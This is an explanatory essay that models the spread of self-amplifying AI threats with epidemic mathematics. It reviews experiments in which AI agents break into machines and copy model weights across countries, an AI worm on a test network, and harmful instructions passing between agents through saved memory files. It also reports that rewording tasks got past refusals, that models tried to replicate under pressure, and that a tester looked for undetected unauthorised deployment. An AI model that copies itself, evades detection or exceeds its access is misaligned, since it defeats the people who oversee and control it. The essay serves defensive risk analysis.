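# Partial measures that slow but do not reverse a self-amplifying AI threat

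## Slowing, reversing and eliminating a threat that spreads

In a self-amplifying process, each case can cause further cases, as when people infected with a disease infect others. Several of the threats that artificial intelligence researchers study spread this way. A model that can copy itself onto a new machine leaves a copy there that can do the same. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, can take up a harmful instruction from one agent and pass it to the next. A system that fails can overload or mislead neighbouring systems until they fail too. A case may be a running copy, an affected agent or a failure, but the same arithmetic describes how the number of cases grows.

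Whether a spreading threat grows or shrinks depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes before it is removed by recovery, deletion or disconnection. The total number of cases grows when R is above 1, holds steady when R is exactly 1 (the replacement level), and shrinks when R is below 1. A measure that cuts R from 5 to 2 therefore slows the growth without reversing it, and the threat still reaches any given size, but later. As a first approximation, then, it is right to say that a partial measure "only buys time".

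Epidemiologists worked this out for disease, and governments relied on it in March 2020. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published that month, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) compared ways to control the new coronavirus without a vaccine and sorted them by whether they aimed to bring R below 1.

Computer scientists had borrowed the theory long before. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published an epidemiological model of computer viruses in 1991, and White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, compared its main results with six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. In the model, a machine is either infected or clean. Each day an infected machine has some probability of passing the virus on, usually by a shared diskette (the birth rate), and some probability of being cleaned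 by an owner who notices the infection (the death rate). The epidemic threshold is the point where the two rates are equal. Below it, a virus disappears after a small outbreak at most. A virus whose birth rate is higher than its death rate can spread, though it may still die out early by chance. In the records, fewer than one in ten of the thousands of known viruses for the DOS operating system had ever turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributed this partly to many viruses lying below the threshold.

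The reproduction number, R, has only recently been applied to AI agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) count any agent session that has adopted an unsafe strategy as a case. The strategy spreads through text in the agents' working context, while the AI model's weights stay the same. In the simplest form of their mathematical model, R is the number of times an affected session hands its state to another before it recovers or is contained, multiplied by the chance that the recipient continues the unsafe plan. They give no value of R for any real deployment and say that finding one would require experiments on instrumented clusters of agents. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that create successors. A line of agents that leaves fewer than one successor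 per member dies out, but a steady supply of new lines can keep the total number of agents up.

### Births, deaths and the replacement level

Two numbers are enough for the simplest version. Take a population of AI copies, where a copy is a running system that can itself help to start more. (A file of model weights sitting on a disk does not count until somebody runs it.) Each copy starts b new copies a day, and defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each day. A copy then lasts 1/d days on average and starts b new ones on each of them, so

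R = b/d.

The population as a whole gains b and loses d per copy per day, which gives the growth rate

r = b − d.

Starting from N copies, there are N × e^(rt) after t days, and the number doubles every ln(2)/r days, or about 0.69/r.

Suppose b is 0.5 a day and d is 0.1 a day. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them in an AI system. Each copy starts a new one every two days and survives for ten, so R is 5. The growth rate is 0.4 a day and the doubling time is 1.7 days. A hundred copies become a million in 23 days, after a little over thirteen doublings.

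If a defence halves b, perhaps because half of the machines that copies used to reach have been patched, R falls to 2.5. The growth rate falls by more than half, to 0.15 a day, because the same removal rate now offsets a larger share of the births. The population reaches a million after 61 days instead of 23. The bought time, meaning the extra days before the threat reaches a given size, is therefore 38 days, and its value depends on how people use it.

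The example shows why R and r should not be confused. Suppose the defenders leave b alone and double d, finding and deleting copies twice as fast. R is again 2.5, but the growth rate is now 0.3 and the number of copies reaches a million after 31 days. This measure delays that point by eight days, compared with 38 for the other measure. Each copy lives half as long as it did under the other measure but produces the same number of offspring in that time. For this reason epidemiologists pair R with a generation time, the average gap between one infection and the infections it causes. Ferguson and colleagues assumed an R of 2.4 for the coronavirus and a generation time of 6.5 days. R is enough to show whether the number of copies will grow or shrink, because b/d passes 1 at the same point where b − d passes zero, but the time available to respond depends on r.

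### Mitigation, suppression, elimination, eradication

A slowing measure, which epidemiologists call mitigation, lowers the growth rate but leaves R above 1. A reversing measure, which they call suppression, brings R below 1 for as long as people keep it up. Ferguson and colleagues, who define the two terms this way, expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no measures at all. The best mitigation package they found combined isolating the sick at home, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from other people. In their model, it cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds and halved the deaths, but still left about 250,000 dead and a peak at least eight times what hospitals could handle. Suppression required distancing for the whole population, on top of home isolation and either household quarantine or the closing of schools and universities.

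Halving the deaths does much more than buy time. Part of the gain came from shielding the people most likely to die, and part came from immunity. The model treats people who recover as immune in the short term, so the virus gradually runs out of people to infect, R drops below 1 on its own, and an epidemic that has spread more slowly stops at a smaller total. Deleting an AI copy from a machine doesn't make the machine immune unless somebody also closes the way in. The same was true of the computer viruses of the 1990s, and in the IBM model a cleaned PC could catch the virus again. Wu and colleagues likewise assume that an agent session that has recovered has no lasting immunity. Slowing the spread is therefore a weaker measure by itself against AI copies than against a virus in people, at least until the copies start to run short of machines.

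Reversal is a direction of travel, and public health has separate words for the destination. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, gives the definitions that came out of a 1997 workshop on the subject:

- Control brings a disease down to a level that people locally will accept, and needs continued effort to keep it there. Diarrhoeal diseases are the example.
- Elimination of an infection brings new infections to zero in a defined area, with continued measures to stop transmission re-establishing itself. Dowdle's examples are measles and polio.
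- Eradication brings new infections to zero worldwide and for good, so that the measures can stop. Smallpox is the one case given.
- Extinction means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. There is no example.

CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, from a 1998 meeting in Atlanta, likewise distinguishes elimination, which is less than global and needs continuing control, from eradication, which is global and does not.

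For AI copies, elimination would mean that none were running in a defined network, with defences maintained against new arrivals. Eradication would mean that none were running anywhere and defences were no longer needed. That is hard to picture while the weights of a suitable model are on public websites, because anyone could use them to restart the spread. Those weights would be a reservoir, which is a source outside the controlled population. Extinction would also require destroying every stored file. Control fits awkwardly in this list, because a disease that stays at a steady low level has an average R of 1, however low that level is.

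The difference between reversal and elimination matters most when defenders lift the measure. A reversing measure changes b or d, and both return to their old values once it is lifted, so any remaining copies grow at the old rate. Suppose defenders start with the same 100 copies and block 90% of all copying for sixty days. R is 0.5, the population shrinks by about 5% a day, and roughly five copies are left at the end. When the defenders stop, R returns to 5, and the five copies become a hundred in seven and a half days and a million about three weeks after that. The remaining copies could still die out by chance, but in this model the line of descent from a single copy does so with probability 1/R, here one in five, and the chance that all five lines die out is one in 3,125.

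The same calculation gives the delay from a temporary measure. A measure that changes the growth rate from r to r′ delays growth by (r − r′)/r days for each day it is in force, provided that some copies survive it. For each day in force, halving b gives a delay of 15 hours, holding the population level gives 24, blocking 90% of copying gives 27, and stopping all copying while removals continue at the usual pace gives 30. The value of a short measure therefore does not jump at the threshold between slowing growth and reversing it, but a measure past that threshold could reduce the population to zero if it lasted long enough.

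Ferguson and colleagues found the same difficulty with the coronavirus. In their model, suppression worked while restrictions lasted, but infections rose again once restrictions ended. More effective temporary suppression led to a larger later epidemic because fewer people had acquired immunity. They also modelled switching distancing and school closures on when weekly intensive-care cases passed a set number and off when cases fell back. Under the stricter packages, this kept hospitals within capacity. But for an R of 2.4, they estimated that a national policy would need distancing in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more away. A vaccine would allow restrictions to end because it would keep R down without them.

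### How much of the spread a measure must block

If a measure stops a share x of all new cases, R falls to R × (1 − x). That product drops below 1 once x exceeds

1 − 1/R.

Stopping growth requires cutting transmission by 80% when R is 5, and by 58% when R is 2.4, as it was for the coronavirus. *The effect of travel restrictions*, a modelling study of the same outbreak in early 2020, tested a "moderate" 25% reduction in how easily the disease passed between people and a "strong" 50% reduction. With an R of 2.4, both would only slow the spread, because even the strong reduction leaves R at 1.2.

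With b at 0.5, d at 0.1 and 100 copies to start with, the results of blocking different shares are as follows.

| Share of copying blocked | R | Growth rate per day | Copies after 30 days | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.40 | 16 million | a million after 23 days |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.15 | 9,000 | a million after 61 days |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 450 | a million after 6 months |
| 79% | 1.05 | 0.005 | 116 | a million after 5 years |
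| 80% | 1 | 0 | 100 | steady on average |
| 81% | 0.95 | −0.005 | 86 | one copy after 2.5 years |
| 90% | 0.5 | −0.05 | 22 | one copy after 3 months |

In the 79% row the copies eventually number a million, and in the 81% row they die out, but the two counts are nearly the same for months. After thirty days they differ by 30 copies, and chance alone would typically move either count by 20 or 30 in that time, so a defender watching the counts could not tell with any confidence which side of the 80% threshold the measure was on. Over weeks or months, a measure's usefulness changes smoothly with its strength, with no jump at the threshold. If a defender needs three months to finish a permanent fix, blocking 60% provides enough time. The threshold determines the eventual outcome if nobody does anything else, and for a measure close to it that outcome may be years away.

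Each additional percentage point of copying blocked gives a longer delay as the threshold approaches. Going from nothing to 50% adds 38 days, the next 20 percentage points add another four months, and the nine after that add four and a half years. Just past the threshold, the decline is equally slow. A measure that blocks 81% of copying has to stay in place for two and a half years before the average falls to one copy, and the population keeps producing new copies as it shrinks. Wu and colleagues give the expected total for a cascade below the threshold. For a single kind of agent, it is 1/(1 − R) cases for each one at the start, including that one. At an R of 0.95 that is 20, so the original hundred would become an expected total of 2,000 before the last of them disappeared. At an R of 0.5 the total would be 200.

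All of this assumes that copies keep finding new machines at the same rate, but real networks depart from this in three ways. The first is that growth can stop because too few uninfected machines are left. White and colleagues simulated a virus on 100 machines with a birth rate five times its death rate, the same ratio as in the example here, and the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. If every machine can reach every other, the plateau comes when 80% are infected, because four out of five attempts to spread then land on a machine that already has the virus, and each infection leads to only one new one on average. This is the same 1 − 1/R rule as before, except that crowding, rather than a defence, blocks the attempts.

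Growth can also be slower than exponential. In the early 1990s, people mostly swapped diskettes with a few colleagues, so a virus soon ran out of nearby machines to infect. White and colleagues found that its worldwide spread could then be close to linear, and common viruses took months or years to become widespread. The dates in the table are therefore too early for anything that has to spread through small, closed circles of contacts. Whether AI copies would face such circles depends on the networks they run on. An internet-wide search for vulnerable machines can reach far more of them than passing a diskette around an office.

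The third departure, which is less favourable to defenders, is that the threshold on an uneven network depends on who connects to whom. Draief and Massoulie's *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that a small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius. This number rises with the density of connections, and a few heavily connected machines, or hubs, can make it very high. Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reported in 2001 that the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani had found no epidemic threshold in the structure of the Internet. If that holds for a given threat, blocking the same share of spread everywhere may never reverse it, and the defence has to concentrate on the hubs. Wu and colleagues allow for unevenness among AI agents by counting how many cases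 of each kind a case of every other kind produces, and computing a single R from the resulting table. An R averaged over all agents could look safe while one densely connected group kept the threat spreading.

### Deleting many copies at once

Some responses leave b and d alone and reduce the number of copies in a single stroke. A cloud company might find and shut down nine-tenths of the copies in one night. Such a one-off removal leaves a share s of the population, and the survivors go on growing at the rate r. They are back at the old number after

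ln(1/s)/r days,

and that is the whole of the bought time. With R at 5 and r at 0.4, deleting 90% of the copies buys 5.8 days. Deleting 99% buys 11.5, and deleting 99.9% buys 17. Each further factor of ten adds the same 5.8 days, however much harder the last copies are to find. Only a removal that gets all of them, or leaves so few that chance finishes them off, does better.

Because the growth rate is in the denominator, a removal delays a threat for much longer if something else has already slowed it. Deleting 90% of the copies sets the threat back 15 days if copying has been halved and 460 days if a measure is blocking 79% of it. If a company deletes 90% of the copies every five days, with b and d otherwise as before, it removes them faster than they can grow back, so the repeated purges amount to a reversing measure.

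Research on border closures can be used to check the formula. Turning away most infected travellers does not stop a country's epidemic, but the epidemic starts with fewer cases, so the delay should follow the same logarithm. A 2014 systematic review, *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, includes a model by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga of pandemic influenza with an R of 2. Stopping 90% of imported cases delayed the epidemic by 11.5 days on average, stopping 99% by 23 days and stopping 99.9% by 35. The formula gives about the same delays for a growth rate of 0.2 a day. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* found the same logarithmic relation for the 2009 influenza pandemic. The delay stayed under 20 days in every country it modelled, even when the simulated restrictions began six weeks before the international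 alert.

One result in the review does not fit the formula. In a model by Hollingsworth and colleagues, cutting air travel by 80% delayed the export of cases by 6.6 days and cutting it by 90% delayed it by 13, but cutting it by 99% delayed it by 133. Scaling logarithmically from the 80% result would give a delay of about 19 days for the 99% cut. The most likely explanation is that the formula holds only while the outbreak at the source is growing exponentially. If a cut delays exports until that outbreak has peaked, fewer and fewer cases are left to export, so the delay becomes much longer. A removal can likewise produce a longer delay than the formula predicts if growth is about to slow for some other reason.

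In March 1992, computer users removed a large number of viruses in a single clean-up. A virus called Michelangelo was due to overwrite data on infected hard disks on 6 March, and after weeks of alarming news coverage people queued for anti-virus software. Michelangelo was fairly rare, but a very large number of people checked their machines within a few days and found many other viruses. These included Stoned, the most common virus at the time, which turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reported incidents rose sharply in the two weeks before the date, then fell below their earlier level for a few months. Part of that drop occurred because people had found viruses in March that they would otherwise have found in April. White and colleagues judged that the clean-up had reduced the world's virus population, but only temporarily, and incidents later rose again.

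Ordinary changes in hardware and software caused the lasting declines of those years. The Stoned virus started out on 5.25-inch diskettes and could spread only through a computer's first diskette drive, so its birth rate fell as manufacturers moved that drive to the 3.5-inch size. Microsoft Windows often would not start on a machine with a virus that infected program files. Users who could not work got rid of the virus, frequently without knowing they had one, and so the death rate of these viruses rose. The Jerusalem virus, among the most prevalent of 1990, caused five incidents in the whole IBM sample in 1994. Viruses in the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up, mostly did not disturb Windows, and by the second quarter of 1995 they accounted for nearly 90% of incidents.

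## AI models that copy themselves onto new machines

A language model is much harder to spread than a diskette virus, which was a small piece of code that would run on almost any PC of its day. A copy of the model needs the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and a machine powerful enough to use them. Researchers have run copying experiments with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and one of these models takes up about 119 gigabytes.

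A full cycle of copying has four steps. The model needs a machine it can reach and control, with enough memory to hold it. It has to get its weights onto that machine, either from the one it already runs on or from a public download site. It then has to install the software that runs the weights and get it to answer requests, which engineers call setting up inference. Finally, the new copy has to repeat the process with another machine, or that chain of copies ends.

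All four parts affect b, the number of new copies that each copy starts per day. Their success rates multiply and their durations add up, so one weak part can hold b near zero however good the others are. The removal rate, d, depends mostly on how soon owners and security staff notice a copy and delete it, and how often they switch off or wipe machines for other reasons. A copy that hides well can lower d.

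### From separate steps to a complete cycle

The UK's AI Security Institute argued for detecting the ability to self-replicate early, because autonomous replication might be especially difficult to reverse once it happens. Its 2025 RepliBench tests covered obtaining computing resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying in place. They tested these skills separately, so no model had to do everything in a single run. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

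Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai combined some of the steps. In an early experiment, two open-weight models started running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reviews this experiment and gives a verdict of "yes and no" on whether it is concerning, partly because of gaps in the statistics. In 2025 the Fudan researchers tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. Some of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough for a personal computer. But the models already had access to the copy's destination, so the trials showed that they could move the weights and get them running, not that they could get into a machine without its owner's permission.

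In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a broader threat it called "rogue replication," in which agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether agents could also break into other machines to copy a model. They put an agent on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. A second machine on an isolated network ran a web application with one planted flaw. They prompted the agent to break into that machine and set up a complete working model there, and they counted a run as successful if the new model answered a request. Claude and GPT models cannot copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so these agents installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their results therefore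 measure how well they copy another model rather than themselves.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the machine | Produced a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

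On these easy targets, installation was the weak step. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, took control of the machine in all 37 runs and started the software in 26, but only six of the resulting models answered a request. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model because its user can train them away, and Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get around them.

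A model that succeeds in 33% of its attempts to copy itself can still spread, because R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, also depends on how many attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it. At 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts to replace itself. When Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that an earlier run had taken over, the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B fell to 9% at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, and R would be about 14 even at the 6% rate. This assumes that the copy keeps finding machines as vulnerable as those in the experiment. Air and colleagues gave the agent the name of its target, and they think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably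 the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

The researchers also ran the whole chain once across four countries. They prepared vulnerable machines in the United States, Finland and India, then started Qwen3.6-27B with one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into the American machine, copied its weights and prompt there and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue.

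As models got better at copying themselves, the largest developers gave this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the list of triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release.

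### A worm on a network of 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let a population of worm copies grow for a week on a test network. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The one they built used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU, to work out how to attack each machine. The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness.

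The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm took administrator control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62%. It took about five days to reach half the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations long.

Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Failures usually occurred because the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. Different copies of the worm then retried the difficult machines until one got through. Installation succeeded 88% of the time, but with the researchers' help. The model kept making errors when it tried to install its own software unaided, so they wrote tools that handled most of the process. A person who releases such a worm on purpose could do the same, and b would then depend on that person's engineering as well as on the model.

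New copies appeared at a roughly steady rate of about three a day at first, then more slowly as the easy machines ran out, so growth was not exponential. The small network may explain part of this, because the copies reserved targets to avoid attacking the same machine twice. Part may also come from the fixed pool of GPUs that ran the model for all the copies in the main runs. Going from one copy to 21 in a week is equivalent to doubling every 1.6 days, but projecting that rate onto a larger network would be a mistake.

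Machines without a GPU could not run the model, so the copies on them sent their queries to copies on machines that had one. Guan and colleagues say that the worm therefore has no single point of failure, and that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned. That is true as long as at least one GPU machine survives. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs. If defenders found all five, and any machine the attacker had contributed, the copies on the other 28 would have no model to use. Those five are hubs, which strongly affect the threshold on an uneven network. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed a complete new copy of itself, including the model, in 69% of 32 attempts.

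Hardware or software changes are less likely to cause a lasting decline in this worm than in the Stoned virus, because closing one way in lowers b by less when the attacker can look for another. Guan and colleagues added three machines with weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. When given the published descriptions of those weaknesses, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

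### Smaller models on cheaper machines

All the copies described so far needed at least one expensive GPU somewhere. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, asked whether a model could copy itself without one. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, concludes that small models may be only months away from spreading across internet-connected household devices. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but they think defenders would struggle to stop it, since the copies would not depend on any one server.

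Their evidence comes from three tests. In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. In the second, they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, held a few layers of the model, and passed its results to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about one every two and a half seconds.

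Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and started a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole replication cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models keep improving at the historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

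*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes simplifications that the experiment's two researchers acknowledged. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server. The worm left a working but different model on each device, so these were copies only in a loose sense, and the spread would have stopped without the server.

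Guan and colleagues found that each target took hundreds of calls to the model. If that meant 300 answers of 500 tokens each, a real replicator running on 15 TV boxes would need about four and a half days for one target, even if the first attempt worked. It would then have to take over 14 more boxes to hold a second copy of the model. That might go quickly if the boxes were all the same product with the same weakness, and very slowly if they weren't. A model spread over 15 machines is also easier to lose. If owners unplug 5% of boxes on a given day, the chance that all 15 stay on is 46%, so more than half of such copies would break down daily unless they had spare boxes.

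There are plenty of devices to infect. *Anthropic惊人预警*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, cites a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf that had infected more than 2 million devices. The report calculates that the same number of TV boxes could hold 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model.

A model small enough to run on one cheap device avoids the problems of being split across several, but it is less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model file was 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, over thirty times faster than Anthropic's TV boxes. It passed six of eight simple checks. It failed one when it issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of three devices. It would presumably do worse at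 a harder task such as breaking into a stranger's television. The four-billion-parameter version would not fit in memory alongside the computer's ordinary programs.

One result suggests that b might rise over time even if nobody releases a better model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate on the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The simple model of growth keeps b fixed, but if copies learn from their predecessors' failures, a defence that holds R just below 1 in the first month may not do so in the third.

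### Why none of this gives a value for R

R is the copying rate, b, divided by the removal rate, d, and in these experiments d was zero. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion detection on their machines, and nobody was looking for the copies. Air and colleagues likewise gave their targets no defensive layers. With no removals, a copy that produces even one successor a year will in theory do so forever, so the formula gives an infinite R even for a worm that a competent administrator might stop in an afternoon.

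The measured values of b are also hard to apply to real networks. Every machine on the Toronto network was vulnerable and could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. A real worm would spend much of its time attacking machines it could not enter. If one machine in a hundred were vulnerable and the worm had no quick way to tell which, b could be nearly a hundred times smaller. Air and colleagues add that their target web applications stored the login details for the host machine where an intruder could read them, which real applications rarely do. The tests show that b can be above zero for models that anyone can download, which nobody had shown for the whole cycle as of 2024. They do not show whether b exceeds d outside a laboratory.

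The tests also measured whether models could spread when instructed to, not whether they would start copying themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute as having seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. Whether models copy themselves unprompted matters a good deal for how likely an outbreak is, but much less for how one would grow, because a criminal can start the first copy as easily as a model can.

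### The dispute over feasibility

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the Anthropic study the day after it appeared. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index records similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

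Kurtzer's point about instructions matters little for a worm that somebody releases on purpose. The open port is a better objection, but in both the Palisade and Toronto experiments the model had to find and exploit a weakness, which partly answers it. The most serious problem for Anthropic's headline is the server that directed the copying. Each copy in the Palisade chain did run on its own weights, but on a data-centre GPU. In none of these experiments did a model break into a cheap device, bring its own weights and keep spreading from there by itself. Zhou and Freeman do not claim otherwise, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

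More general doubts concern the size of the weights, the network traffic from copying them and the shortage of suitable machines. Size is a real obstacle for capable models in homes, but hardly one for any model in a data centre. Moving 119 gigabytes takes 16 minutes between two data centres over a one-gigabit-per-second link, and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Saxton's 768-megabyte file would cross the same home connection in five minutes.

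Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect a replicating agent by its large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning, but they doubt that defenders would act in time. They cite the security firm Mandiant, which put the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. The agents also moved the weights in several different ways, and companies that work with AI transfer large models and start new servers every day. A television box that suddenly sends out gigabytes would be easier to notice, but few households would be watching. The Toronto worm left consistent traces on the network, but its makers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so those traces may not help against a worm designed to survive.

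The shortage of suitable machines is the strongest of these doubts at present. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. A threat confined to those servers would spread fast, with a new copy within the hour, but would soon run short of new machines. Household devices are far more numerous and less guarded, but far slower. The sceptics' case weakens as small models improve, because more capable models can then run on household devices.

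### Two weeks to respond

Zhou and Freeman give the doubling time only as "days". If it were three days, for illustration, and a device maker needed two weeks to write, test and send out a fix, the number of copies would double 4.7 times in those two weeks. That is 25-fold growth, so 100 copies on the day of the alarm would become about 2,500 by the day the fix was ready. An outbreak that started with a single copy and went unnoticed for its first ten days would have 24 days to grow, enough for eight doublings, and would reach 256 copies.

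The maker may have no fix and rely on purges instead. Suppose it can find and delete 90% of the copies every two weeks. The copies return to their earlier number in ten days, but the next purge is 14 days off, so there are two and a half times as many copies at each purge as at the one before. To hold the number level, each purge would have to catch 96% of them.

| Doubling time | Growth in two weeks | Share each fortnightly purge must remove to hold the number level |
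|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 645-fold | 99.8% |
| 3 days | 25-fold | 96% |
| 6 days | 5-fold | 80% |
| 12 days | 2.2-fold | 55% |

If something else slows the spread so that the copies double every six days, the 90% purge that was failing will instead halve their number every two weeks. But purging every two weeks would be hopeless at the speed of the Palisade chain. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, 100 copies would pass a million in about 12 hours, and only a lack of machines would stop them.

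How much copying defenders must block to reverse the growth depends on how long each copy lasts as well as on the doubling time. If copies double every three days and last ten days each, R is 3.3 and defenders have to block 70% of copying. If they last a hundred days, R is 24 and defenders have to block 96%. How long a copy would survive once people were looking for it is therefore as important as how fast copies spread, but researchers have studied it much less.

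METR's Frontier Risk Report, from early 2026, examines the problem inside AI companies. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says that, for part of the work, a tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, playing an evil Claude and looking for a way to launch an unauthorised deployment without getting caught. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also collaborated on the study. An AI company owns the machines such a deployment would run on, keeps records of what they do and can switch them off, so copies there ought not to last as long as copies elsewhere, such as on several million television boxes that nobody controls in this way.

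## Harmful instructions that pass from agent to agent

A harmful instruction can spread through a network of AI agents without anyone copying a model. Each agent already runs on a model, so the instruction only has to reach the agent as text and change its behavior. That text can be just a few paragraphs long, while a self-copying model has to transfer gigabytes of weights.

Harmful instructions can pass from agent to agent because a language model reads its owner's instructions, the files it opens and the messages it receives as one stream of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's orders from orders in somebody's document. Many agents also keep files between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations, stores an agent's standing instructions and memories as text and loads them at the start of a session. If a message gets an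 agent to save a harmful instruction there, it will later be loaded along with the owner's rules. If the saved text also includes an instruction to pass it on, the agent may put it into messages to other agents or into documents that they later read.

A contact occurs when an agent reads text that came from an infected agent. The reader becomes infected if it adopts the instruction and can pass it on. Wu and colleagues put agents that read the text but do nothing with it in a separate category, "exposed". An agent recovers when it drops the instruction, or when somebody deletes the text or resets the agent. Recovery brings no immunity, so the agent can be reinfected the next time it reads the text. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of alarm spreading among simulated agents in an evacuation, found that an epidemic model with reinfection fitted the results better than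 one with lasting immunity, though neither fitted the whole course well. It found no evidence that alarm needed a critical mass of agents before it could spread.

### A threshold for agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out an early threshold for the spread of harmful instructions between agents. They simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, which reads both images and text. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair sent the other a question and a picture from its album. The researchers placed one doctored image in one agent's album. An agent that held the image tended to send it on and produce harmful questions and answers. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

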